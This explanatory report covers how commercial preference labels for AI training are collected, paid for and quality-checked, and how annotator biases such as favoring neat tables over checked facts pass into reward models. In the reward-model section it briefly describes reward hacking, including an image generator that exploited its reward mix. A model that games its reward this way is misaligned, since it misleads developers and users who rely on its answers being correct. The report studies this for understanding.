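# Piece-rate pay and agreement-based quality control in commercial preference labeling

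## What preference labeling is and who does it

Preference labeling is paid work in which a person reads a prompt and two answers from an AI model and says which answer is better. AI developers buy these judgments in bulk and train models on them. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models, Lambert explains that developers collect comparisons because people can usually recognize a better answer long before they could write one themselves.

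Annotators, the people who make the judgments, rarely work directly for the developer whose model they help train. A vendor recruits them, pays them, checks their work and sells the labels. Many vendors pay by the task and score annotators by how often they agree with someone else. Whether these practices lead annotators to favor speed and agreement over catching mistakes depends a good deal on the task.

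### One preference comparison

Suppose the prompt asks which finals of the men's European football championship Spain has won, and against whom. Response 1 is a neat table with a line of background on each match, listing the Soviet Union in 1964, Italy in 2008, Italy in 2012 and England in 2024. Response 2 is one plain sentence with the same answers, except that it gives Germany as the opponent in 2008. Response 2 is right. Someone who skims can easily miss the mistake in Response 1, because both responses list the same four years and Spain did knock Italy out of the 2008 tournament, but in the quarter-final.

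The annotator now picks from a fixed set of options. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven options used for a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA bought: either response can be slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither is valid. The annotator also writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. Annotators may use a search engine but not a language model.

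NVIDIA's guidelines rank correctness above clarity and formatting, so an annotator who looks up the 2008 final should choose Response 2, though how strongly depends on whether one wrong opponent in four counts as a major mistake. To an annotator who doesn't look it up, both answers seem correct and Response 1 is much better laid out. The guidelines call the clearer of two correct answers "better", so that annotator picks Response 1 and writes that it presents the titles in a clear table with useful context. Nothing about this label looks wrong, because it is ordinary for a reason to mention only the layout. Wang and colleagues found keywords related to correctness in about half of the written reasons and keywords related to coherence in about half.

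NVIDIA asked three to five annotators to judge each comparison independently, then averaged the three labels closest to one another. With five annotators, this meant discarding two labels. If four of the five miss the same important detail, the one correct label will normally be among those discarded.

### From choices to a reward model

The developer uses the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

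P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. For a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 divided by 1.368 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73 annotators in 100 choose the table, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, in the table's favor, regardless of whom Spain actually played in 2008.

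The developer then has the main model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The kind of mistake in the labels now matters more than the number of mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets, and it models a careless annotator as someone who tosses a coin on some share of the comparisons. Coin tosses weaken a preference but don't reverse it. If 80% of careful annotators prefer the correct answer and a quarter of all labels are coin tosses, the correct answer still wins 72.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5). The gap between the two answers' reward scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.97, but the correct answer still scores higher.

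If 60% of annotators miss the same false claim because the table looks authoritative, and choose the table, the correct answer wins only 40% of the time. The gap then turns negative. Buying ten times as many labels from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong order.

One wrong label does little harm, but the same bias repeated across many labels can distort training. If annotators favor tidy tables over checked facts in thousands of comparisons, the reward model will score tidy tables highly, and training will push the main model toward tables whether or not their contents are true. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. According to Lambert, systematic biases pass straight from the data into the model, and hard optimization against the reward model amplifies them. Developers now plan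 for reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image generator first trained on a mix of preference and other rewards. Its developers then studied how the best version had exploited that mix and trained a second version with extra rewards to stop it. Because the rewards were mixed, this is weak evidence about preference labels in particular.

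Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the same labeled pairs.

### What developers still use it for in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Software can check some answers without human judgment, as with a math problem that has a known solution or a program that must pass tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning stage relied entirely on such checks, partly because noise in a reward model might have obscured the signal. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes splitting quality into explicit criteria, having a language model judge each one, and combining the results into a score. Other developers reuse existing reward models. The final training stage in *Rufus-Air*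 (2026) took its scores from an open reward model, with no new human labels.

Preference labels are still used for tasks that can't be checked automatically. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for these tasks, but in practice they are not separate. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both a model that writes rubrics and a model that applies them, so mistakes in the pairs can also reach the final model through rubric-based scoring.

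Large developers still collect human preferences. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material behind the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers on outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Scale AI, a large vendor, lists "model preference ranking" among its projects for investment bankers and other finance specialists. None of these disclosures gives volumes, so how much current models depend on human comparisons is unknown. Google Cloud recommends preference data for subjective preferences that are hard to define, which is roughly the role it now fills. If automatic checks have taken over the easily checked tasks, the comparisons left for people are probably the ones where a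 wrong label is hardest to notice.

### The chain from developer to reviewer

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva traced at least 30 companies that supply human data work of all kinds to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list is based on public records and is likely incomplete; in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Some suppliers are outsourcing firms with employees or contract staff, while others run platforms where independent contractors pick up tasks online. Scale AI owns one of these platforms, Outlier, and Nieman Lab names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its customers.

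The NVIDIA dataset is a rare case where most of the labeling chain is public. NVIDIA chose the prompts, generated pairs of answers with 17 models and supplied the guidelines. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, did the same for non-English prompts. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part.

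The developer buying the labels knows which models wrote the answers and what the labels are for. According to Lambert, a typical contract costs about $500,000 and the work arrives in batches, with much of the early work discarded while goals and methods settle. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that outsiders normally never see. The vendor returns finished labels, and it can be hard to tell from them how the annotators worked. For instance, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts ("better"), while Translated's clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or tacitly, to give firm verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. A developer that cannot separate a vendor's habits from the difficulty of the prompts will have at least as much trouble telling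 whether annotators checked the facts in an answer.

The vendor is better placed, since it assigns the tasks, pays for them and keeps the annotators' records.

The annotator gets the prompt, the two answers and the instructions, and often little else. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that projects commonly carry a nickname instead of the client's name, that workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that training materials are confidential. Her own reporting covers other tasks, such as classifying posts and selling photographs, on the same kind of platform. Fast Company Middle East cites reports that Scale AI gives its big clients code names. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room while training InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model.

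In the last step, a second person, the reviewer, sees the annotator's choice and reason and accepts, corrects or rejects them. Liu and colleagues call checking by experts the workhorse of quality control in the industry. In the football example, the reviewer will catch the mistake only by looking up the final too, because nothing in the label or the reason suggests a mistake.

### What counts as a subtle error

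A subtle error in an answer is a real fault that a quick reading misses and most annotators do not report. "Italy, 2008" is an example. It is factually wrong, and an annotator who has checked the match record could convince the others by showing it to them.

The fault also has to be serious enough to change the choice. In an example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a user asks who won the 2024 championship. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right. The first has more mistakes, but it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for.

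Checking a record can't settle a matter of taste. For example, Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. An annotator who is the only one to prefer the second poem hasn't found an error that the others missed. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference.

Ambiguous guidelines can also lead careful annotators to disagree. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) cites OpenAI's 2022 instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators could judge helpfulness and harmlessness by company policy, their own views, or the community's, so two of them can reach different answers while both following the instruction. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why agreement between annotators is so often low. Clearer wording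 in the guidelines might reduce this kind of disagreement, but more time per task would not.

Liu and colleagues model random carelessness as a coin toss, so different people make mistakes on different comparisons and in either direction. Subtle errors lead many people to make the same mistake on the same comparison, and can mislead a fairly diligent annotator who checked three of the table's four rows.

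Disagreement figures are a poor way to distinguish subjective tasks from annotator mistakes. NVIDIA discarded any comparison where even the three closest labels lay more than two points apart on its scale, on the grounds that either the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something important. If every annotator misses the same subtle error, there is no disagreement, and the comparison passes the filter as good data.

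### The argument against the two rules

The case against combining pay per task with scoring by agreement has six premises.

1. Many vendors pay annotators per task, often only for work that someone accepts.
2. Many vendors score annotators by how often their labels agree with a reviewer's or with other annotators'.
3. Pay per task shortens checking, because every extra minute on a comparison lowers the annotator's hourly earnings.
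4. Agreement scoring discourages lone dissent, because an annotator who expects to be the odd one out also expects a lower score.
5. Subtle errors are the cases where the dissenter is right.
6. Laboratory studies of annotators seldom reproduce these conditions.

If the first five hold, annotators whose vendors use both piece-rate pay and agreement-based quality control should miss subtle errors more often than they would under other rules. The sixth would explain why published experiments might not show this.

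Pay and quality control practices vary across the industry. Scale AI told SOMO that contributors on its Remotasks platform are paid per task. Coyne notes that OpenAI's 2022 screening penalized annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they did not filter workers on agreement in 2022.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition when annotators are scored against the majority, since a subtle error is one that most annotators do not report. It fails when they are scored against a reviewer who looks things up, because the lone annotator who wrote "Germany" then matches the reviewer and gets credit for catching the error. The argument therefore depends heavily on how reviewers spend their time.

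The third and fourth premises are about human behavior and could be wrong. Pay per task might even encourage annotators to check their work, since an annotator who earns nothing for a rejected comparison has a reason to get it right. The strength of that incentive depends on the terms of payment.

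## How annotators are paid

A piece rate is a fixed sum for a task, however long the task takes. Vendors set different conditions for paying it. Some vendors that advertise an hourly rate actually pay by the task, while others pay by the hour but only up to a time limit.

### Pay by the task

In "pay-per-task" projects on Alignerr, the platform through which the data company Labelbox recruits annotators, annotators earn money for a task only after it has passed review and reached a queue labeled DONE. In "pay-per-accepted-task" projects, the task also needs the status "Accepted", which Alignerr describes as a separate step from passing review. An annotator can therefore get a comparison through review and still earn nothing for it. Alignerr's payment FAQ doesn't explain what might stop a task between the two steps, so annotators have little way of judging the risk in advance.

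Alignerr projects can also pay per conversation turn. In some preference work, the annotator chats with a model and picks the better of two answers at each turn. At $1.50 a turn, for example, a four-turn conversation would pay $6. The annotator earns more for a conversation with more turns, but not for spending longer on each answer.

The choice between these rules is permanent once a project starts, but the rate can change. Annotators earn the rate in effect when they submit a task, so someone who opens a task at $6 and submits it after a cut to $5 gets $5.

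Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, pays only for approved tasks, regardless of how long they took. Its job adverts still quote hourly figures, which Mindrift says describe how it prices a project based on the effort it expects a task to need. In its example, one trainer on a project quoted at $30 an hour completes ten tasks in an hour, while another completes three.

Mindrift advertises $30 an hour but doesn't state the price of a task. If it expects each task to take 12 minutes, the price would be a fifth of $30, or $6. A trainer who completes five tasks an hour would earn the advertised $30, while one who completes ten would earn $60 and one who completes three would earn $18.

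Those sums assume that every task gets approved. In general,

hourly earnings = tasks per hour × price per task × share approved

If a reviewer rejects two of the fast trainer's ten tasks, that trainer still earns $48. The reviewer would have to reject seven of the ten to reduce the fast trainer's pay to what the slow trainer earns with a perfect record. Mindrift tells its contributors that speed helps their earnings "pile up more quickly" but that poor work typically isn't approved, and it advises them to balance speed and quality. On these numbers, working fast pays much better unless rejections are very common or have some further consequence, such as removal from the project.

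### Pay by the hour, with and without a cap

Workers on an hourly wage are paid for any extra time they spend checking. Alignerr always pays its reviewers by the hour, even on projects where it pays annotators by the task. In the football example, a reviewer who spends five minutes looking up the 2008 final is paid for that time, while an annotator paid by the task earns nothing for the same search.

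Alignerr also pays hourly wages to everyone it hires through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Two people doing the same kind of comparison may therefore be paid under different rules depending on where they signed up. Comparing their labels would be an easy way to test whether piece rates matter, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers that now also supplies annotators, pays by the hour up to a time cap on each task. Annotators start and pause a timer, and they aren't paid for time beyond the cap. An annotator who reaches the cap still has to submit the task and resubmit it if it needs revisions.

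The table shows three pay rules applied to a single comparison, using the same $30 rate and 12 minutes as before and assuming the annotator's work is approved. Figures in parentheses are the equivalent hourly earnings.

| Time spent | $6 per accepted task | $30 an hour, no cap | $30 an hour, capped at 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $6 ($60) | $3 ($30) | $3 ($30) |
| 12 minutes | $6 ($30) | $6 ($30) | $6 ($30) |
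| 20 minutes | $6 ($18) | $10 ($30) | $6 ($18) |

Handshake's rule works like a wage below the cap, so an annotator gains nothing by rushing through an easy comparison. Above the cap it works like a piece rate, so a comparison that needs 20 minutes of checking pays as badly as it would at Mindrift.

Handshake bases its caps on the average time similar tasks have needed, which affects how often annotators reach them. Minutes saved on one task don't carry over to the next. Under a 12-minute cap, an annotator who spends 6 minutes on one comparison and 18 on a harder one averages 12, but is paid for only 18 of the 24 minutes because the last 6 minutes of the harder comparison are unpaid. That works out to $22.50 an hour instead of $30.

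Some projects on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, have had a stricter version of the cap. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier workers said they earned the full rate up to the time limit and a lower rate after it. Two of them, on different continents, said they were paid nothing for a task they hadn't finished when the overtime ran out, though this wasn't true of every project. One American teacher spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and would be paid nothing if time ran out.

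Even without an explicit cap, a vendor can put hourly workers under time pressure by removing the slow ones. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, tracks its contractors' hours with monitoring software. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means roughly "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Nearly all said that as a project went on, the demands rose while the time allowed and the pay fell. One retail specialist's limit for a task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Afraid of losing the work, a television writer switched off the tracker while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after passing the limit. Their tasks were probably longer than preference comparisons; the retail specialist was writing requests designed to make models fail.

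If annotators read and check off the clock, tasks also look quicker in the vendor's records than they are. A vendor that bases its time limits on recorded times, as Handshake does, would then tighten those limits further.

### Flat pay and accuracy bonuses

An hourly wage with no cap is a form of flat pay because it doesn't depend on the annotator's answers. The form more familiar from academic studies is a fixed sum for taking part, such as $5 for a session of 20 comparisons. A participant who checks every fact earns the same $5 as one who clicks through in three minutes. Rushing saves time but doesn't let the participant earn more from the same study, whereas a pieceworker who rushes can go straight on to the next paid task if there is one.

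An accuracy bonus is extra money for each answer that matches one the experimenter already knows is right. In the football example, the annotator might earn an extra 50 cents for choosing Response 2. This gives the annotator a direct financial reason to look up the 2008 final, but someone has to establish the correct answer beforehand, which is expensive to do for every comparison a developer buys.

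Commercial bonuses can reward annotators for how much work they do. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) describes a woman in Texas, whom he calls Anna, who chatted with Google DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and chose the better of two responses each time. She earned about $14 an hour plus bonuses for high productivity, which gave her a reason to hurry even though her base pay was hourly.

### Who bears the cost of lost time

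Under a piece rate, annotators earn nothing for the time they spend on a rejected task, though Mindrift sometimes allows a second attempt. An annotator who thinks a rejection was a mistake has to take it up with support. Mindrift also doesn't pay for tasks that expire. It gives each task a time window because its clients have deadlines, and a task that nobody submits in time goes back into the pool. Annotators can decline tasks without penalty, but this protects them only if they can tell beforehand how long a task will take. With a comparison, they may not know that until they have started checking.

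Hourly pay shifts these costs to the vendor, at least up to any cap. The vendor pays for a careless label even if it throws the label away, so it has more reason than a piece-rate vendor to watch its workers closely. This may be why hourly pay so often comes with timers and monitoring software.

Training is another cost. One British contractor told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about 36 hours on paid work for Outlier and 12 on unpaid training. His rate was $15 an hour, but spread over all 48 hours it comes to $11.25. Mathematicians on the same platform have had similar experiences. According to circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a friend of hers went through two hours of unpaid onboarding before his first math project. The advert promised $50 an hour, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's work, at $25. For the rest, he had to write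 questions that a model would struggle with, and he earned nothing when the model solved one too quickly. (circe is the pen name of a research engineer at a company that develops language models.)

Other vendors do pay for some of this time. In its advert for a research generalist, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor promises a short paid assessment and $50 to $60 an hour. Handshake's timer would also cover time spent reading instructions if the annotator reads them after starting the task and stays within the cap.

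Changes to the guidelines create extra work that is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any invoice. When Dzieza tried labeling clothes in photographs on Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform, he found that repeated updates had lengthened the instructions to 43 printed pages. An annotator on a piece rate isn't paid for reading each new version, and may have to redo work that was correct under the old one. An hourly annotator usually gets some pay for rereading, though a time limit based on how long tasks took under the old guidelines could be too short for the new ones.

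Vendors can also refuse to pay after the work is done. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared two models' answers for roughly five hours a day over three days and expected to earn $20 to $30, or about $2 an hour at most. Outlier then suspended the worker's account for a policy breach and paid nothing. This report comes from one person, and Outlier did not respond to AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

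### Lawsuits over pay

Lawsuits might have forced vendors to explain their pay rules under oath. So far they have mostly produced allegations.

The largest settlement known so far is in *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a class action filed in San Francisco in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleged that Scale AI recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an employment law firm's account of the case, adds the allegation that the company docked pay when a task took longer than the company had estimated. If that is true, the advertised hourly wage was in practice capped. The allegation fits what Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch, though both accounts come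 from people with grievances against the company.

Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million in a settlement that a court has preliminarily approved. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled before trial, no court has ruled on how the company calculated pay.

The legal dispute was mainly about whether annotators were employees or independent contractors. The classification affects pay for lost time because California employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, includes unpaid training time in its claims against Scale AI and Surge AI, a rival vendor. It filed the Surge case in May 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports an allegation that Surge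 gained a "major windfall in labor costs". Two years earlier, Surge annotators had told Dzieza that the company paid them for training. Surge may have changed its practice, or its rules may have varied by project.

A federal Department of Labor investigation of Scale AI could have settled some of these questions, but the department dropped it in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported. On the same day, a former employee filed another suit against the company. She had moved from contract work to an hourly job and then a salaried one, so her case is unlikely to produce much evidence about piece rates.

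Mercor's case is at an earlier stage. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes a complaint filed in a Texas federal court in May 2026 over the contractor status of more than 30,000 people. By June, Mercor was asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is usually private, so if Mercor succeeds, any testimony about its time limits and deductions will probably not become public.

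### How common piece rates are

In 2023 Dzieza found that most work on Remotasks was paid at a piece rate, from a few cents to several dollars per task, and that tasks could take seconds or hours. Scale AI's September 2023 statement, *Scale and Remotasks*, mentions quarterly pay reviews that take account of local rent, healthcare and transportation, but gives no formula for pricing a task. Former employees told Dzieza that prices also depended on the number of available annotators and the urgency of the job.

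Anna also reached the Sparrow project through Remotasks, but she was paid by the hour, so the most detailed account of a preference annotator from that period does not describe piece-rate work. However, people in the industry told Dzieza that basic comparisons like hers sold for about $1 each. At that price, a vendor paying $14 an hour needs about 14 comparisons an hour to cover the wage, or one every four and a quarter minutes. Hourly pay moves the risk of slow work from the annotator to the vendor, which gives a vendor selling by the comparison a strong reason to push for speed.

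Since 2023, vendors have recruited many more specialists, usually advertising hourly rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily survey of vendors' listings, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median rate ranged by vendor from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

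Vendors that advertise hourly rates may still pay by the task. Mindrift quotes hourly figures for work that it pays by the task. Alignerr has a median of $100 an hour in the AITraining.jobs survey for math and science roles open to US residents, but its rules allow a project to pay by the task. The survey counts only roles with an hourly rate, so it would miss any work advertised as piecework. It also covers every kind of AI training work, and many of the highest-paid specialists write questions or rubrics instead of comparing answers.

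Vendors' own pages are better evidence. Mindrift pays for all work by the task. Outlier shows contributors either their "pay rate per task or total hours worked", so it evidently pays both by the task and by the hour. Handshake and Mercor pay by the hour, with time limits. None of these vendors publishes what share of its preference comparisons is paid each way, and no public count covers the industry.

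The gap is wider for annotators who work for outsourcing firms. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identifies 116 firms that supply data annotation or content moderation through their own workforce instead of an open platform, and 94% of them locate at least some of the work in the Global South. The list doesn't record how each firm pays. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he had earned $1.20 an hour at such a firm, CloudFactory, before he switched to Remotasks, so hourly pay at these firms isn't necessarily good.

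The first premise of the argument, that many vendors pay per task, is therefore true of several large platforms but unproven for preference comparisons as a whole. It may also be too narrow, because an annotator with an hourly wage and a 12-minute cap has the same reason as a pieceworker to stop checking after 12 minutes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 American data workers. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour. AWU-CWA is a union that campaigns for these workers, and the survey covers many kinds of data work, so its results are only a rough guide to preference labeling.

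## How annotators are scored by agreement

An agreement score is the share of an annotator's labels that match another label for the same comparison. The other label can come from a majority of annotators, a reviewer, a gold question (a task with a preset answer), or the same annotator on an earlier day. Catching a mistake can raise an annotator's score against one of these and lower it against another.

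### What each score can detect

Suppose five annotators compare the two answers about Spain's European finals. Three skim and choose Response 1, the neat table that wrongly gives Italy as the 2008 opponent. Two look up the match and choose Response 2.

| Label compared with | Annotator who skimmed | Annotator who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five | Match | No match |
| Reviewer who skims | Match | No match |
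| Reviewer who looks up the final | No match | Match |
| Gold question with the correct answer | No match | Match |
| Own label on a repeat | Probably a match | Probably a match |

Comparing an annotator's labels with the majority's is cheap because nobody has to know the correct answer. It catches people who click at random or misread the instructions, but not mistakes that most annotators make. A reviewer who takes the time to look can catch those, as can a gold question written to test for them. Self-agreement measures only consistency, so an annotator who always prefers tables will score about as well as one who always checks the facts. Liu and colleagues favor self-agreement for preference work because many comparisons have no true answer to check against.

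### Matching the majority

Toloka's *Majority vote*, a help page last updated in July 2023, describes how the crowd-work platform scored workers by their agreement with the majority. The customer decides how many people label each task, say five, and how many matching answers make a majority, say three. Once all five have answered, the platform compares each answer with the majority's and counts a match as a "correct task response". It then calculates each worker's percentage of correct responses over recent tasks. The customer can use this figure to set a skill level, accept all of the worker's answers, or ban the worker.

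In one of Toloka's examples, the platform scores annotators on up to ten answers and bans anyone who has at least three results and a score below 65%. In another, a score below 40% leads to a 30-day block.

Three results are very little evidence. A worker who matches the majority 80% of the time still has a 10% chance of matching it at most once in three tasks, which is enough for a ban. A worker who chooses between two answers by coin toss, while the other four workers each pick the better answer 80% of the time, matches the majority about 58% of the time because their own vote counts toward it. That worker has roughly a 60% chance of avoiding a ban after the third task.

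Toloka treats a majority answer as indirect confirmation that the answer is right. This is reasonable when annotators make mistakes independently. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of being misled by the same well-formatted table, the majority is wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the annotators who checked the table are then marked incorrect.

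Toloka itself advised against using the rule for tasks with no right answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" Choosing between two poems about a goldfish is a similar task. Toloka also warned against using the rule when there are many answer options. This could be a problem with NVIDIA's seven-option scale, because three annotators who all prefer Response 2 may choose three different labels (slightly better, better and much better).

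Toloka had a separate rule against rushing. *How to check Tolokers* explains that customers who know a task takes at least 15 seconds can suspend workers who repeatedly finish faster. This catches people who click without reading, but someone who reads both answers without checking them will easily pass.

### Matching a gold question

Appen, another labeling company, tests annotators before and during a job. Its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes an entry quiz followed by more test questions at intervals that the customer chooses. Annotators see the right answer and the reason for it, unless the customer hides them. According to the company's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, an annotator who falls below the minimum accuracy at any time loses access to the job, and Appen disregards all of their answers.

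Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, which annotators shouldn't be able to tell from ordinary tasks. The questions should be hard enough to test people but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions. Customers can accept several answers to a subjective question.

That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with testing for subtle errors. Suppose a customer turns the football comparison into a gold question and 60% of annotators get it wrong. Appen automatically pauses a job when too many people miss and contest its test questions. Scale AI's *Rapid Quality*, a guide to reading test-task results, says most healthy projects score around 70–80% and suggests that many test tasks below about 40% may mean the instructions need work. A good question about a subtle error can therefore produce the same warning signs as a badly written one,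 and the customer has to read it closely to tell the difference.

Scale AI also describes the opposite problem. If annotators score around 90% on test tasks but audits of their ordinary work turn up more mistakes, the customer may need harder test tasks.

### Matching a reviewer

HumanSignal makes Label Studio, a program many teams use to collect and check labels. Its *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments* explains that when a reviewer fixes a label, the agreement between the original and corrected versions counts toward the annotator's performance score. Scale AI's *Review Labeler Performance*, older documentation for its Studio software, says that an annotator's accuracy on ordinary tasks depends on how much a review changed the original. Reviewers' accuracy depends in the same way on how much the customer's own audits change their work.

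Under this rule, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it gives every annotator a perfect score, so the same work can get a good or bad score depending on who reviews it.

Many labels never reach a reviewer. HumanSignal lets a project review only a sample of its tasks. Kognic, another maker of annotation software, calculates an "alignment score" for how well an annotator's first version meets the reviewer's expectations, and treats a high score as a sign that reviewers needn't check the work before accepting it. This frees reviewers to concentrate on weaker annotators. But an annotator who overlooks the same things as the reviewer also earns a high score, and their later labels may get almost no review.

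### When a consensus becomes the gold answer

Labelbox, the company behind Alignerr, sells software that can combine these scores. When several people label an item, the software treats the first label entered as the consensus until a reviewer chooses another, even if most annotators chose differently. If the first annotator skims and picks the wrong label, and the next two check and pick the right one, the wrong label stays in place unless the reviewer changes it. In Labelbox's *How to customize your annotation review process*, the reviewer approves an item by choosing a winner, so the reviewer has to make a decision but not necessarily look anything up.

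A project manager can then turn winners into benchmarks, Labelbox's term for gold questions. Labelbox's *Benchmark* describes an option called "Infer automatically" that does this in bulk. Every annotator on the project receives the benchmarks, which fill the first five places in the queue. Each later item has a 10% chance of being a benchmark. According to Labelbox's *Quality analysis*, a single-choice answer scores either 0% or 100% against the benchmark.

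These steps can turn a majority's mistake into the standard for everyone who joins later. Three of five annotators choose the table. A reviewer skims it and approves their choice, and the manager converts the approved winners into benchmarks. Annotators who look up the 2008 final then get 0% on that item, while those who skim get 100%. Someone who labels 100 items will meet about 15 benchmarks (the first 5, plus 10% of the other 95), so the mistake lowers a careful annotator's average by about 7 percentage points. If the item is among the first five, it lowers the average by 20 points until the annotator labels more benchmarks.

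A reviewer can prevent this by checking before approving, and a manager can remove a bad benchmark later, but only if someone notices the error. When a customer corrects a wrong gold answer, Appen updates annotators' scores and lets people who failed because of it keep working. Customers are supposed to find bad questions by looking at how many annotators miss or contest them. This can fail when most annotators make the same mistake as the gold answer, because most of them pass and only the few who checked have reason to contest it.

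Agreement can also help the careful annotator if the vendor uses it to grade the comparison rather than the person. HumanSignal's *Task agreement and how it is calculated* describes a score that averages agreement over every pair of annotators. Five annotators make ten pairs, so a unanimous comparison scores 100%, one with a single dissenter scores 60%, and a three-to-two split scores 40%. The vendor can set a project to keep tasks below a chosen level from being marked complete, and a reviewer can search for unreviewed tasks below 100%. The lone annotator who wrote "Germany" then prompts a second look at the comparison. The vendor decides separately whether that annotator also loses points.

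### Agreement by chance

A plain percentage of matching choices can make two annotators look more alike than they are. Suppose each independently chooses the longer answer 80% of the time. Both will choose the longer answer in 64% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8) and the shorter one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree 68% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

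A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators agree 74% of the time and would agree 68% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor even though 74% sounds respectable.

How well the correction works depends on how the labels are recorded. NVIDIA's datasets, for example, record whether an annotator preferred Response 1 or Response 2, not whether they preferred the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first half the time, each of these two annotators will choose Response 1 about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48, so their shared habit makes them look more reliable. Two annotators who always picked the longer answer without reading either response would get a kappa of 1, the maximum.

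Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every label is the same. *PairPref* (2026) describes two annotators who checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports the percentage of agreement for this reason. It used a trained in-house team to rate single answers from AI models, and all three annotators agreed 81% of the time.

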